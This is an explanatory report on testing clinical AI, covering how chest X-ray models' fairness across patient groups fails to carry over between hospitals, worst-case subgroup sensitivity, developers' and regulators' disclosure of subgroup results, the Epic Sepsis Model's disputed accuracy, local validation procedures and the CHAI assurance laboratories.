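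Subgroup tests can reveal faults. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes how Glocker and colleagues tested models on X-rays from Stanford. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 20% of people without the condition, then scored each group by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its sensitivity. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the score was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. A developer that saw this gap would have good reason to withhold the product.

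Developers can often repair such a fault, at least in their own data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this with the Boston X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. (They are a different team from the one that tested the Oxford COVID-19 model in Vietnam.) In standard models for detecting an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some training methods closed the gap with little loss of AUROC. One gives extra weight to whichever group has the worst results. Another trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal features, and trains the model to make those predictions less accurate.

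These repairs have side effects. When models were identifying X-rays with nothing wrong, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed illness had larger gaps in calibration. The same predicted risk of 20% could then correspond to different actual risks for young and old patients.

More data does not always help either. *When More is Less* (2023) used X-rays from four hospitals and found that adding a second hospital's images to the training data could lower accuracy for the worst-served group. Diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others, so a model can learn to recognise the hospital from the image and use that to guess the diagnosis.

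Even if every repair worked, relying on the developer would be justified only if the model's results for a group in the developer's data predicted its results for that group in the buyer's hospital.

### Black patients in Boston and patients in Lusaka

If a developer finds that its model works equally well for Black and White patients in Boston, a hospital in Lusaka, Zambia, cannot conclude that the model will suit its own patients. The Boston test does not cover the differences in patients and equipment between the two cities. Patients in Lusaka are more likely to have tuberculosis or HIV, which affect what an X-ray shows. They may also reach hospital at a later stage of illness, and the hospital may use an older X-ray machine.

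The label "Black" covers different mixes of patients even at two American hospitals. Yang and colleagues' first version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), gives the figures:

| X-rays with this label | Boston, Black patients | Boston, White patients | Stanford, Black patients | Stanford, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 13.4% | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.4% |
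| No abnormal finding | 44.3% | 34.6% | 11.7% | 9.4% |

These differences matter because a model can infer a patient's race from an X-ray far better than a radiologist can. In Boston, a model could gain a little accuracy by reporting no illness more often for Black patients. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that helps in the training data but has no clinical basis. The model would then miss more illness among Black patients, which a subgroup test in Boston could catch. In Lusaka, nearly every patient is Black, so the same shortcut would make the model more likely to miss illness in almost everyone, and comparing racial groups would not reveal the problem.

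### 3,456 models from one hospital's X-rays

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's fairness on data from its training site predicts its fairness elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, each to detect an enlarged heart, an effusion, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or the absence of any abnormality. They divided patients by age, by sex, by race, or by sex and race together. For each of the 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, they trained 216 models that differed in training method, settings and random starting point.

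For each model, the team measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model misses. They compared the youngest adults with the oldest, women with men, Black patients with White patients, and Black women with White men. They then tested the models on X-rays from Stanford, Alicante in Spain, Hanoi in Vietnam, and two datasets collected in Bethesda, Maryland.

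Overall AUROC carried over well. In every combination, models that ranked patients better in Boston also tended to rank them better elsewhere.

Fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For collapsed lung and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models with a smaller gap in Boston tended to have a larger one elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three. For a developer choosing the fairest model, the Boston results were therefore a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere in only half of the combinations.

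These correlations compare models with one another, so they matter most to a developer choosing between versions of a product. They do not measure how large the gap would be at a particular hospital.

The international part of the experiment was also narrower than the list of cities suggests. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so the eight of 16 combinations that involve race were tested outside Boston only at Stanford. The Spanish and Vietnamese X-rays were used to test only age and sex, and Hanoi's dataset held about 1% of the outside images. None of the data came from Africa, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that is fair in Boston would do in Lusaka. But fairness by sex and race did not carry over reliably even from Boston to Stanford, so a hospital in Zambia has little reason to assume it would carry over there.

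### How a gap opens at a new hospital

One model went the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, it gave false all-clears to ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues break down any such gap in the same way:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + (rise in missed illness for group A − rise for group B)

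A developer can measure and reduce the gap in a model's performance between patient groups at the hospital where the model was developed. How that gap changes at a new hospital depends on the new hospital's patients, equipment and records, so measuring the change takes data from that hospital. In every setting where the team measured this change separately, it contributed significantly to the gap at the new hospital. A developer could therefore remove the original gap entirely and still sell a model that performs worse for women than for men at the next hospital.

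### A better clue in the developer's own data

In the same experiment, the amount of demographic information a model encoded, which a developer can measure on its own data, predicted fairness elsewhere rather better. The team measured this by freezing each trained model and testing how accurately its internal features predicted the patient's age, sex or race. Models that encoded more also had larger fairness gaps in Boston, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations the team reports.

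They then imitated a developer who has only Boston data and must choose one model to send abroad. They tried eight rules for choosing among models whose AUROC was close to the best, and compared each choice with the model that would have been fairest at the new site. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The training method that uses a second network to predict the patient's group kept the gaps smallest.

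The average covers 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. According to the team's description of the data, 26 were American, and the 16 from Spain and Vietnam concerned only age and sex. The method works only for attributes that the developer has recorded. Removing demographic information can also do harm, because some of it is medically relevant, as sex is to breast cancer. Yang and colleagues think deployers should decide whether a model may use such information as a stand-in for other causes of disease.

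### Later evidence

Several later studies used the same public datasets, so they are not fully independent of the first. One of them, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), found a similar mismatch between results on local and outside data. Its models trained first on artificial X-rays and then on real ones from Boston. Compared with training without the artificial images, the fairness gap was about the same on Boston test data but 16% smaller on average on outside data. A developer who tested only on local data would have missed this improvement and could miss a decline in the same way.

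*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that performance was better for men than for women, and worst for people under 40, in all three of its X-ray datasets, which came from Stanford, Bethesda and Alicante. This suggests that some weaknesses do recur between countries. However, the result for younger patients relies on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Young people tend to have fewer of the conditions being detected, so their F1 score could be low even if the model read their X-rays equally well.

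Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, cast doubt on the more reassuring half of the original result, that overall accuracy carries over. Two of them had also worked on the 3,456 models. This time they trained 1,800 models on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi, and tested them on 71,433 from Boston. Across all the Boston images, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy at the training sites. But the team's search program found 55,000 Boston images, 77% of the total, on which models that were more accurate at the training sites tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60. The overall correlation hid this because those models did better on the remaining images.

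The team checked the chosen images on models that had played no part in the search, because a program searching for the worst case might be expected to find some negative result. Random selections of images kept a strong positive correlation. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation is a weaker finding, since it describes a tendency across many models and does not mean that the best one becomes the worst.

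Models that did better overall did worse on patients with diseases of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest. A developer who tests only by age, sex and race would not find this, because the affected patients did not fall into the usual demographic groups.

Treatment can create another hidden group. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on pairs of images and text. Performance differed more by age than by sex or race. All six models were worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models apparently relied on the tube, so they were weakest on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A clinic that sees patients before treatment would have many more of these patients than a large teaching hospital.

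A subgroup's sensitivity also depends on the threshold. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested models developed on the Bethesda data at other hospitals. At Stanford, one model still usually ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it, with an AUROC above 0.82. But at the threshold chosen in Bethesda, its sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. A fairness test at that threshold would have found almost no gap between groups, because the model missed nearly every patient with fluid. A hospital therefore needs each group's sensitivity and specificity as well as the difference between groups.

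None of this later work fills the gap in the evidence on race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* uses datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, but again only those from Boston and Stanford record race. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares Asian, Black and White patients, but only in Boston.

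### How much an average can hide

Buyers often see only an overall figure. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate how badly a model could be doing for one group without contradicting that figure. If *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is the group's share of the people with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity for the group is:

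*S*min = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

The formula assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. Walston and colleagues apply it to Lunit INSIGHT CXR, one of the products from the tuberculosis tests. The software's sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies, so it would miss 160 of 1,000 people with disease. If 470 of the 1,000 are women and all 160 missed cases are among them, the software finds the disease in 310 of the women, or 66%, and in all of the men.

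The 47% is women's share of all patients in the studies, so the example assumes disease was equally common in both sexes. The example is also a worst case. There is no evidence that the product does this badly for women, but a buyer who knows only the 84% cannot rule it out.

The possible shortfall grows quickly as the group gets smaller. The table gives the lowest possible sensitivity for groups of three sizes.

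| Overall sensitivity | Group is 47% of cases | Group is 14% of cases | Group is 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 79% | 29% | 0% |
| 97% | 94% | 79% | 40% |

The middle column matches the typical share of Asian patients in the studies that recorded ethnicity. At that share, a product with an overall sensitivity of 84% could miss every ill Asian patient. Even at 97%, the sensitivity Google's eye-screening software achieved in India, a product could miss most of the cases in a group that made up 5% of all cases.

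### What developers disclose

Publishing subgroup results would show how well a model works for each group in the developer's own population, but few studies do so. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients in a group and the results for it, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. More recent studies were no more likely to report subgroup results.

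Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported subgroup results about as often as other studies did. The estimate is imprecise, and their true odds of reporting them could be anywhere from half to nearly twice those of other studies. Still, the finding does not support the idea that having outsiders run the tests would be enough to get subgroup results published.

Few FDA summaries of AI devices report subgroup results, though the share has risen. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Sixty of them (8.7%) gave results for at least one subgroup, and 17 gave results by race or ethnicity. The share with any subgroup results rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards.

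*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of the device summaries, 15.5% described the race or ethnicity of the test patients and 43.5% described their sex. Summaries counted towards these figures even if they did not report how well the device worked for each group.

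*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the package inserts of 20 radiology products approved in Japan. None gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer. For one lung-nodule product, sensitivity ranged from 75.9% to 80.6% across three manufacturers. A hospital can use such figures to check how a product performed on its make of scanner, and the same format would work for groups of patients.

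A developer may have run subgroup tests without publishing them, so these counts do not measure how much testing takes place, but buyers cannot use results they have not seen.

Many published tests also had too few patients to compare subgroups. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 datasets from studies of tuberculosis software were too small to compare men with women. Each sex needs about 139 people with tuberculosis, which matches the formula in the first section for a five-point margin of error. At 10% prevalence, a study would need about 2,800 patients, and one in Lesotho and South Africa had 1,232. Comparisons by ethnicity or HIV status would usually need many more, because those groups are rarely as close to equal in size as men and women.

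### Subgroup testing as a first screen

Defenders of subgroup testing can accept these limits and still want developers to do it first. It takes little extra work for a developer that already has labelled X-rays and knows the patients' age and sex, and it can rule out a bad model before dozens of hospitals spend months testing it. Some weaknesses also have causes in the patients themselves, so they can recur at other hospitals. Tuberculosis software, for example, performs worse on people who have HIV.

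Subgroup results can also help a buyer whose patients differ from the developer's in a known way. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases in people over 60 and 70% in younger people. If 80% of the developer's cases were over 60, its overall sensitivity would be 86%. A hospital where only 20% of cases are over 60 could expect about 74%. This assumes the model's sensitivity in each group stays the same at the new hospital, so the hospital should treat 74% as a forecast to check. Yang and colleagues accept that subgroup results may help deployers adapt a model, but think monitoring it where it is used may be worth more than a developer's guarantee.

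A bad subgroup result is more useful than a good one. If a model misses a third of women's cases in the developer's own data, a buyer elsewhere would need strong local evidence before using it on women, whereas a good result does not remove the need for a local test. Small differences between models deserve less weight in either direction. In the five combinations with a negative correlation, a developer who kept only the model that was fairest on its own data would have tended to discard the ones that were fairer elsewhere.

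Developers could make the screen stronger with little extra work by running their models on public X-rays from other hospitals in their own country and abroad, as the academic teams did. That would have exposed the Stanford threshold failure before any patient was involved. The hospital in Lusaka would still have to collect its own cases, because the public datasets in these studies include no X-rays of patients in Africa, and only the U.S. datasets record race.

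## A sepsis model in American hospitals, where testing was left to the buyer

American hospitals should find local testing easier than a hospital in Lusaka would, because most keep electronic records and many of the larger ones employ data analysts. Yet hundreds of them installed the same sepsis prediction model before anyone independent of its developer had published a test of it.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure of the diagnosis while sepsis is developing. More than half of American hospitals use the electronic record system made by Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from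 0 to 100, based on data already in the record, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The test at Michigan

The University of Michigan's health system used the model and had researchers who could check it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

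At the hospital's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had given antibiotics in time to most of the 843 without the model's help. The other 183 had not received them promptly, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one who might have benefited from the alert.

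According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the university paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, within weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that each health system must set its own thresholds, and that the researchers had picked a low one suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. But the model caught only a third of cases at the low threshold and would have caught fewer at a higher one. Changing the threshold also would not change the model's AUROC of 0.63.

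The company also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). This access helps hospitals that have already bought the system more than those still choosing one.

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the model in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends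 on hospital factors*. Epic's own figure was more accurate for its model of general deterioration, for which Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 from Epic's data.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted it to local data. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

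| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It performed best where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and less well at the two specialist centres, where more cases began later in complicated hospital stays. Epic suggests a starting threshold of 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would have caught a larger share, but with more false alarms.

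Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis before then (last row of the table). These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases there in which the model gave a usable warning from 60% to about 42%.

More than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, after its weakness had become known, compared with 95 that used the new one. It is also unclear how much either version helps patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced the model's alerts. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may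 simply have recorded more mild cases.

### What counts as sepsis

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each side defined a case. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which would not help that doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and discarded the model's scores that came too late to be useful. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not call its analysis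 wrong.

Dutta and colleagues summarise two other tests of the first version that fit this explanation. In one, researchers defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. In the other, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

Dutta and colleagues also measured the effect of the definition directly. They trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, then ran it for five and a half months without showing staff the scores. They evaluated the same predictions for 198,494 encounters in three ways.

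| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; the model's training target | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

All three definitions of sepsis are established, so two testers could each follow accepted practice and get AUROCs that differ by 0.09. The difference could be larger if they included different patients. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and those patients are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

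### Which predictions count

Testers also have to decide which of a patient's many scores to use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tried two ways of doing this on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, using the second version of the model without local training.

The usual method gives each patient one score. For patients who developed sepsis, the team took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score from their whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

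For each hour of a stay, the team then took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. By this measure, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also assumed that staff would mute a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, so that an early false alert could silence a later correct one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

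The one-score method depends on knowing when sepsis will begin, which bedside staff don't know, and it ignores false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later became septic. But the hourly figure depends on the chosen time windows. Wong and colleagues, who also scored individual predictions but pooled them differently, found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. A hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list once per stay can reasonably use the one-score result, but it needs the hourly result if nurses have to respond to every alert.

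### The case for recurring local validation

When results vary this much, a buyer may doubt that another hospital's test shows how the model will perform in their own. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue against relying on such tests in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*.

Youssef and colleagues note that researchers rarely study whether a model is useful once hospitals have it, so external validation has become the final test by default. Testers often choose outside data because the data are available, even if the patients are unlike those at the many hospitals that buy the model. Youssef and colleagues also cite Van Calster and colleagues' argument that favourable tests cannot validate a model permanently.

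Many models also use information about how a hospital organises care, and Youssef and colleagues argue that such models should not be expected to work everywhere. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how. Staff also respond differently to the same output, so a model that is accurate elsewhere may not be useful locally.

They propose the following procedure, borrowed from the way software companies maintain models:

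1. Before using the model, the hospital tests it on its own past records.
2. It then runs the model in "silent mode" on current patients, recording the output without acting on it and comparing it with what happens. A hospital without suitable past records can start here.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the data from the silent period.
4. Once staff are using the model, the hospital repeats the test at intervals and retrains the model if performance drops.

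The sepsis model is good evidence for testing locally. Michigan could not have learned from a study done elsewhere that it needed a threshold of 14 when Emory needed 37. The model is weaker evidence for replacing external validation with local testing. Michigan's 2021 study was a local test, but it also served as external validation for every other customer and gave them good reason to doubt the model. A hospital that ignored outside results would have to run a silent trial for months to learn the same thing.

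### Few cases, doubtful labels and treated patients

Small hospitals would struggle to find enough sepsis cases to test the model. Dutta and colleagues recorded a combined 102 cases under Sepsis-3 and 19 under SEP-1 at Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals in five and a half months. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes 369 cases, by the formula in the first section. The two hospitals together would need about 20 months to reach that number under Sepsis-3 and nearly nine years under SEP-1, and by then the patients or the software would probably have changed.

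Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. But adapting a model is different from measuring how well it works, and refitting on too few cases can make it worse, as happened with the suicide-attempt score in the first section.

Local labels are also unreliable. Sepsis has no single confirming test, and the Sepsis-3 rules that Wong and colleagues used count a patient as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If no one notices a patient's sepsis, the patient is labeled as not having it, and a correct alert is counted as a false alarm. Having doctors review records is more reliable but slow. Dutta and colleagues checked their automated labels against 35 randomly chosen records.

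Once staff act on a model's alerts, their treatment changes the outcomes that testers use to score it. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients who are about to deteriorate, and early treatment prevents this in 40 of them. The records will show 60 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so more effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these treatments "confounding medical interventions". If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it may start to rate such patients as low risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that few developers account for this, and that current reporting guidelines do not require them to.

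Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a patient may be labeled as having sepsis partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

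Silent mode avoids the problem only while nobody relies on the model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. Repeating a local test after deployment is therefore harder than running the first one, but the proposal depends on both tests.

Leaving testing to the buyer also duplicates work, because each organisation that adopts the model has to match its record fields to the model's inputs, label its own cases and choose a threshold. Health systems can divide this work among their hospitals, and some researchers propose shared laboratories for organisations that cannot.

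### Which American hospitals test their models

An editorial published with the Michigan study urged health systems to pay for data scientists who can evaluate models, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. The latest national figures on testing come from an American Hospital Association survey that 2,253 hospitals answered in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their record systems. The table covers those hospitals and counts only tests on their own data or their health system's. Its last two columns appear to give the share that tested all or most of their models.

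| Type of test | At least a few models | All or most models | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Checks after installation | 79% | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Fewer than half of the remaining hospitals said that they tested none of their models. For accuracy, 15% answered that they did not know, and for bias, 21% did. Testing has become more thorough. In 2023, only 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% for bias. Press reports on the 2023 survey made testing look rarer than it was, because they gave similar figures, 61% and 44%, as the share of hospitals that tested any of their models.

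Healthcare Dive reports that in the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to check both accuracy and bias locally, and that the researchers feared a "growing digital divide". Hospitals also tested inpatient risk models more often than models for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

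Poorer hospitals have fewer models to test. Using the 2025 survey, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals in the top fifth by operating margin were 13 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar hospitals with lower margins. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) again included questions about local testing, but Richwine and colleagues analyse only which hospitals use AI and where they get it.

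These surveys probably overstate how much testing happens at each site. One person, usually the chief information officer, answers for the hospital, and nobody checks how good the tests were. A small hospital can also answer yes because its parent system ran a test elsewhere. That test may not show how well the model works at the small hospital, given how much the first sepsis model's performance varied within one network.

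British health workers interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* also questioned whether every site could keep up the testing and maintenance and spare the clinicians' time. They expected some clinicians to avoid any AI product that added to their workload unless they had to use it, and to resist acting as gatekeepers without specialist training. Some suggested giving the job to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to a central body. They said that taking part in a validation study is good training, but that usually only staff at larger centres get the chance.

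### A district hospital with paper records

A district hospital without electronic records could not run the Epic model, which needs a steady supply of digital vital signs and laboratory results. It might still be offered software that reads X-rays, or a model that uses a few measurements typed in by a nurse. But the hospital would have no digital records for the first step of Youssef and colleagues' procedure, and in silent mode someone would have to write down every output and outcome by hand.

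For a condition like sepsis, that is a lot of work. If 3.3% of patients developed it, as in the Boston study, the hospital would need about 11,200 patients to find 369 cases. At ten minutes per paper record, one person would need about a year to check them all, and the hospital would have to repeat the work after a major update.

A smaller check is still worthwhile. Once staff have confirmed that the hospital measures the model's inputs, they can run a trial for a few weeks. Each day, a nurse counts the patients the model flags, and a doctor examines them to see how many are ill. This would show whether the hospital could cope with the alerts and roughly how often they were right. The Manila tuberculosis programme set a workable threshold from similar counts, though it had a laboratory test to confirm cases.

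As in Manila, counting flagged patients would not show how many ill patients the software misses, and a small random sample of cleared patients would contain almost no missed cases. To get a usable estimate of sensitivity, the hospital would have to rely on a larger test elsewhere, preferably at hospitals with similar patients and equipment.

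## Shared test data and registries in the United States, India, China and tuberculosis control

A district hospital that relies on a larger test done elsewhere needs someone to run that test and publish the result. Governments, charities and industry groups have proposed testing products once on behalf of many buyers. They use words such as "registry", "benchmark" and "lab" loosely for four different arrangements. The table shows which population shifts each arrangement can detect.

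| Arrangement | What it holds | Shifts it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Product registry | Each product's approvals, inputs, intended patients and published evidence | None directly, though a buyer may notice a missing input or an untested age group |
| Hidden test set | Patients with known diagnoses whom developers never see | Case mix, measurement and the relation of findings to disease, if the set includes patients like the buyer's |
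| Testing laboratory | Hospital data on which it scores products for a fee | The same, and it can select particular groups if the customer asks |
| Results registry | Predictions and outcomes that hospitals report after deployment | All four shifts, including changes over time, if hospitals record the outcomes |

Hidden test sets and laboratories do not show differences in prevalence well, because the organiser decides how many ill people to include. In the South African comparison of 12 tuberculosis products, a third of the people had the disease, so a screening programme would have to recalculate the positive predictive value for its own population. Product registries depend on what developers disclose, and few publish results for subgroups.

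### The American assurance laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. At the end of 2023, its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test AI products before hospitals bought them. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) explains that hospitals were under pressure to adopt AI and had no formal system for evaluating it.

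The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) wanted about 30 assurance laboratories, and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, promised to publish report cards in a public registry (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*). Some of the laboratories would be at member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford (Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*).

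In October 2024, CHAI released draft rules for certifying assurance laboratories and a standard "model card" that describes a product much as a nutrition label does (CHAI, 2024). At a meeting that month, about 80 people from member organisations had still not settled who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay, how to disclose conflicts of interest, or how poorly funded hospitals would get the results (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*).

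The first certified tester opened in May 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes its terms. The company BeeKeeperAI would run heart-failure models on patient records from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The developer would pay a price that depended on the data, the time and the complexity of the model, and would decide whether to publish the result. A hospital that wanted a test on its own patients would have to arrange one itself.

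At launch, BeeKeeperAI had no models to test and expected none soon. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many start-ups were not ready and that another validation could "create waves" for those already selling a product. A company with customers has little to gain from paying for a test it might fail. Mount Sinai had also invested in BeeKeeperAI, the kind of conflict of interest that CHAI required its certified testers to disclose.

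Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in June 2024 Republican lawmakers criticised the involvement of Google and Microsoft, and warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Critics including the investment firm a16z argued that established companies would gain control over which products reached the market. The laboratories also raised concerns about intellectual property, especially if they were in academic hospitals.

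In October 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and refused to fund assurance laboratories with public money. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that O'Neill also called CHAI a potential cartel that could pressure start-ups to join, and that two laboratories had been certified by then. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI. Anderson replied that CHAI wanted to build trust through transparency and was not a gatekeeper.

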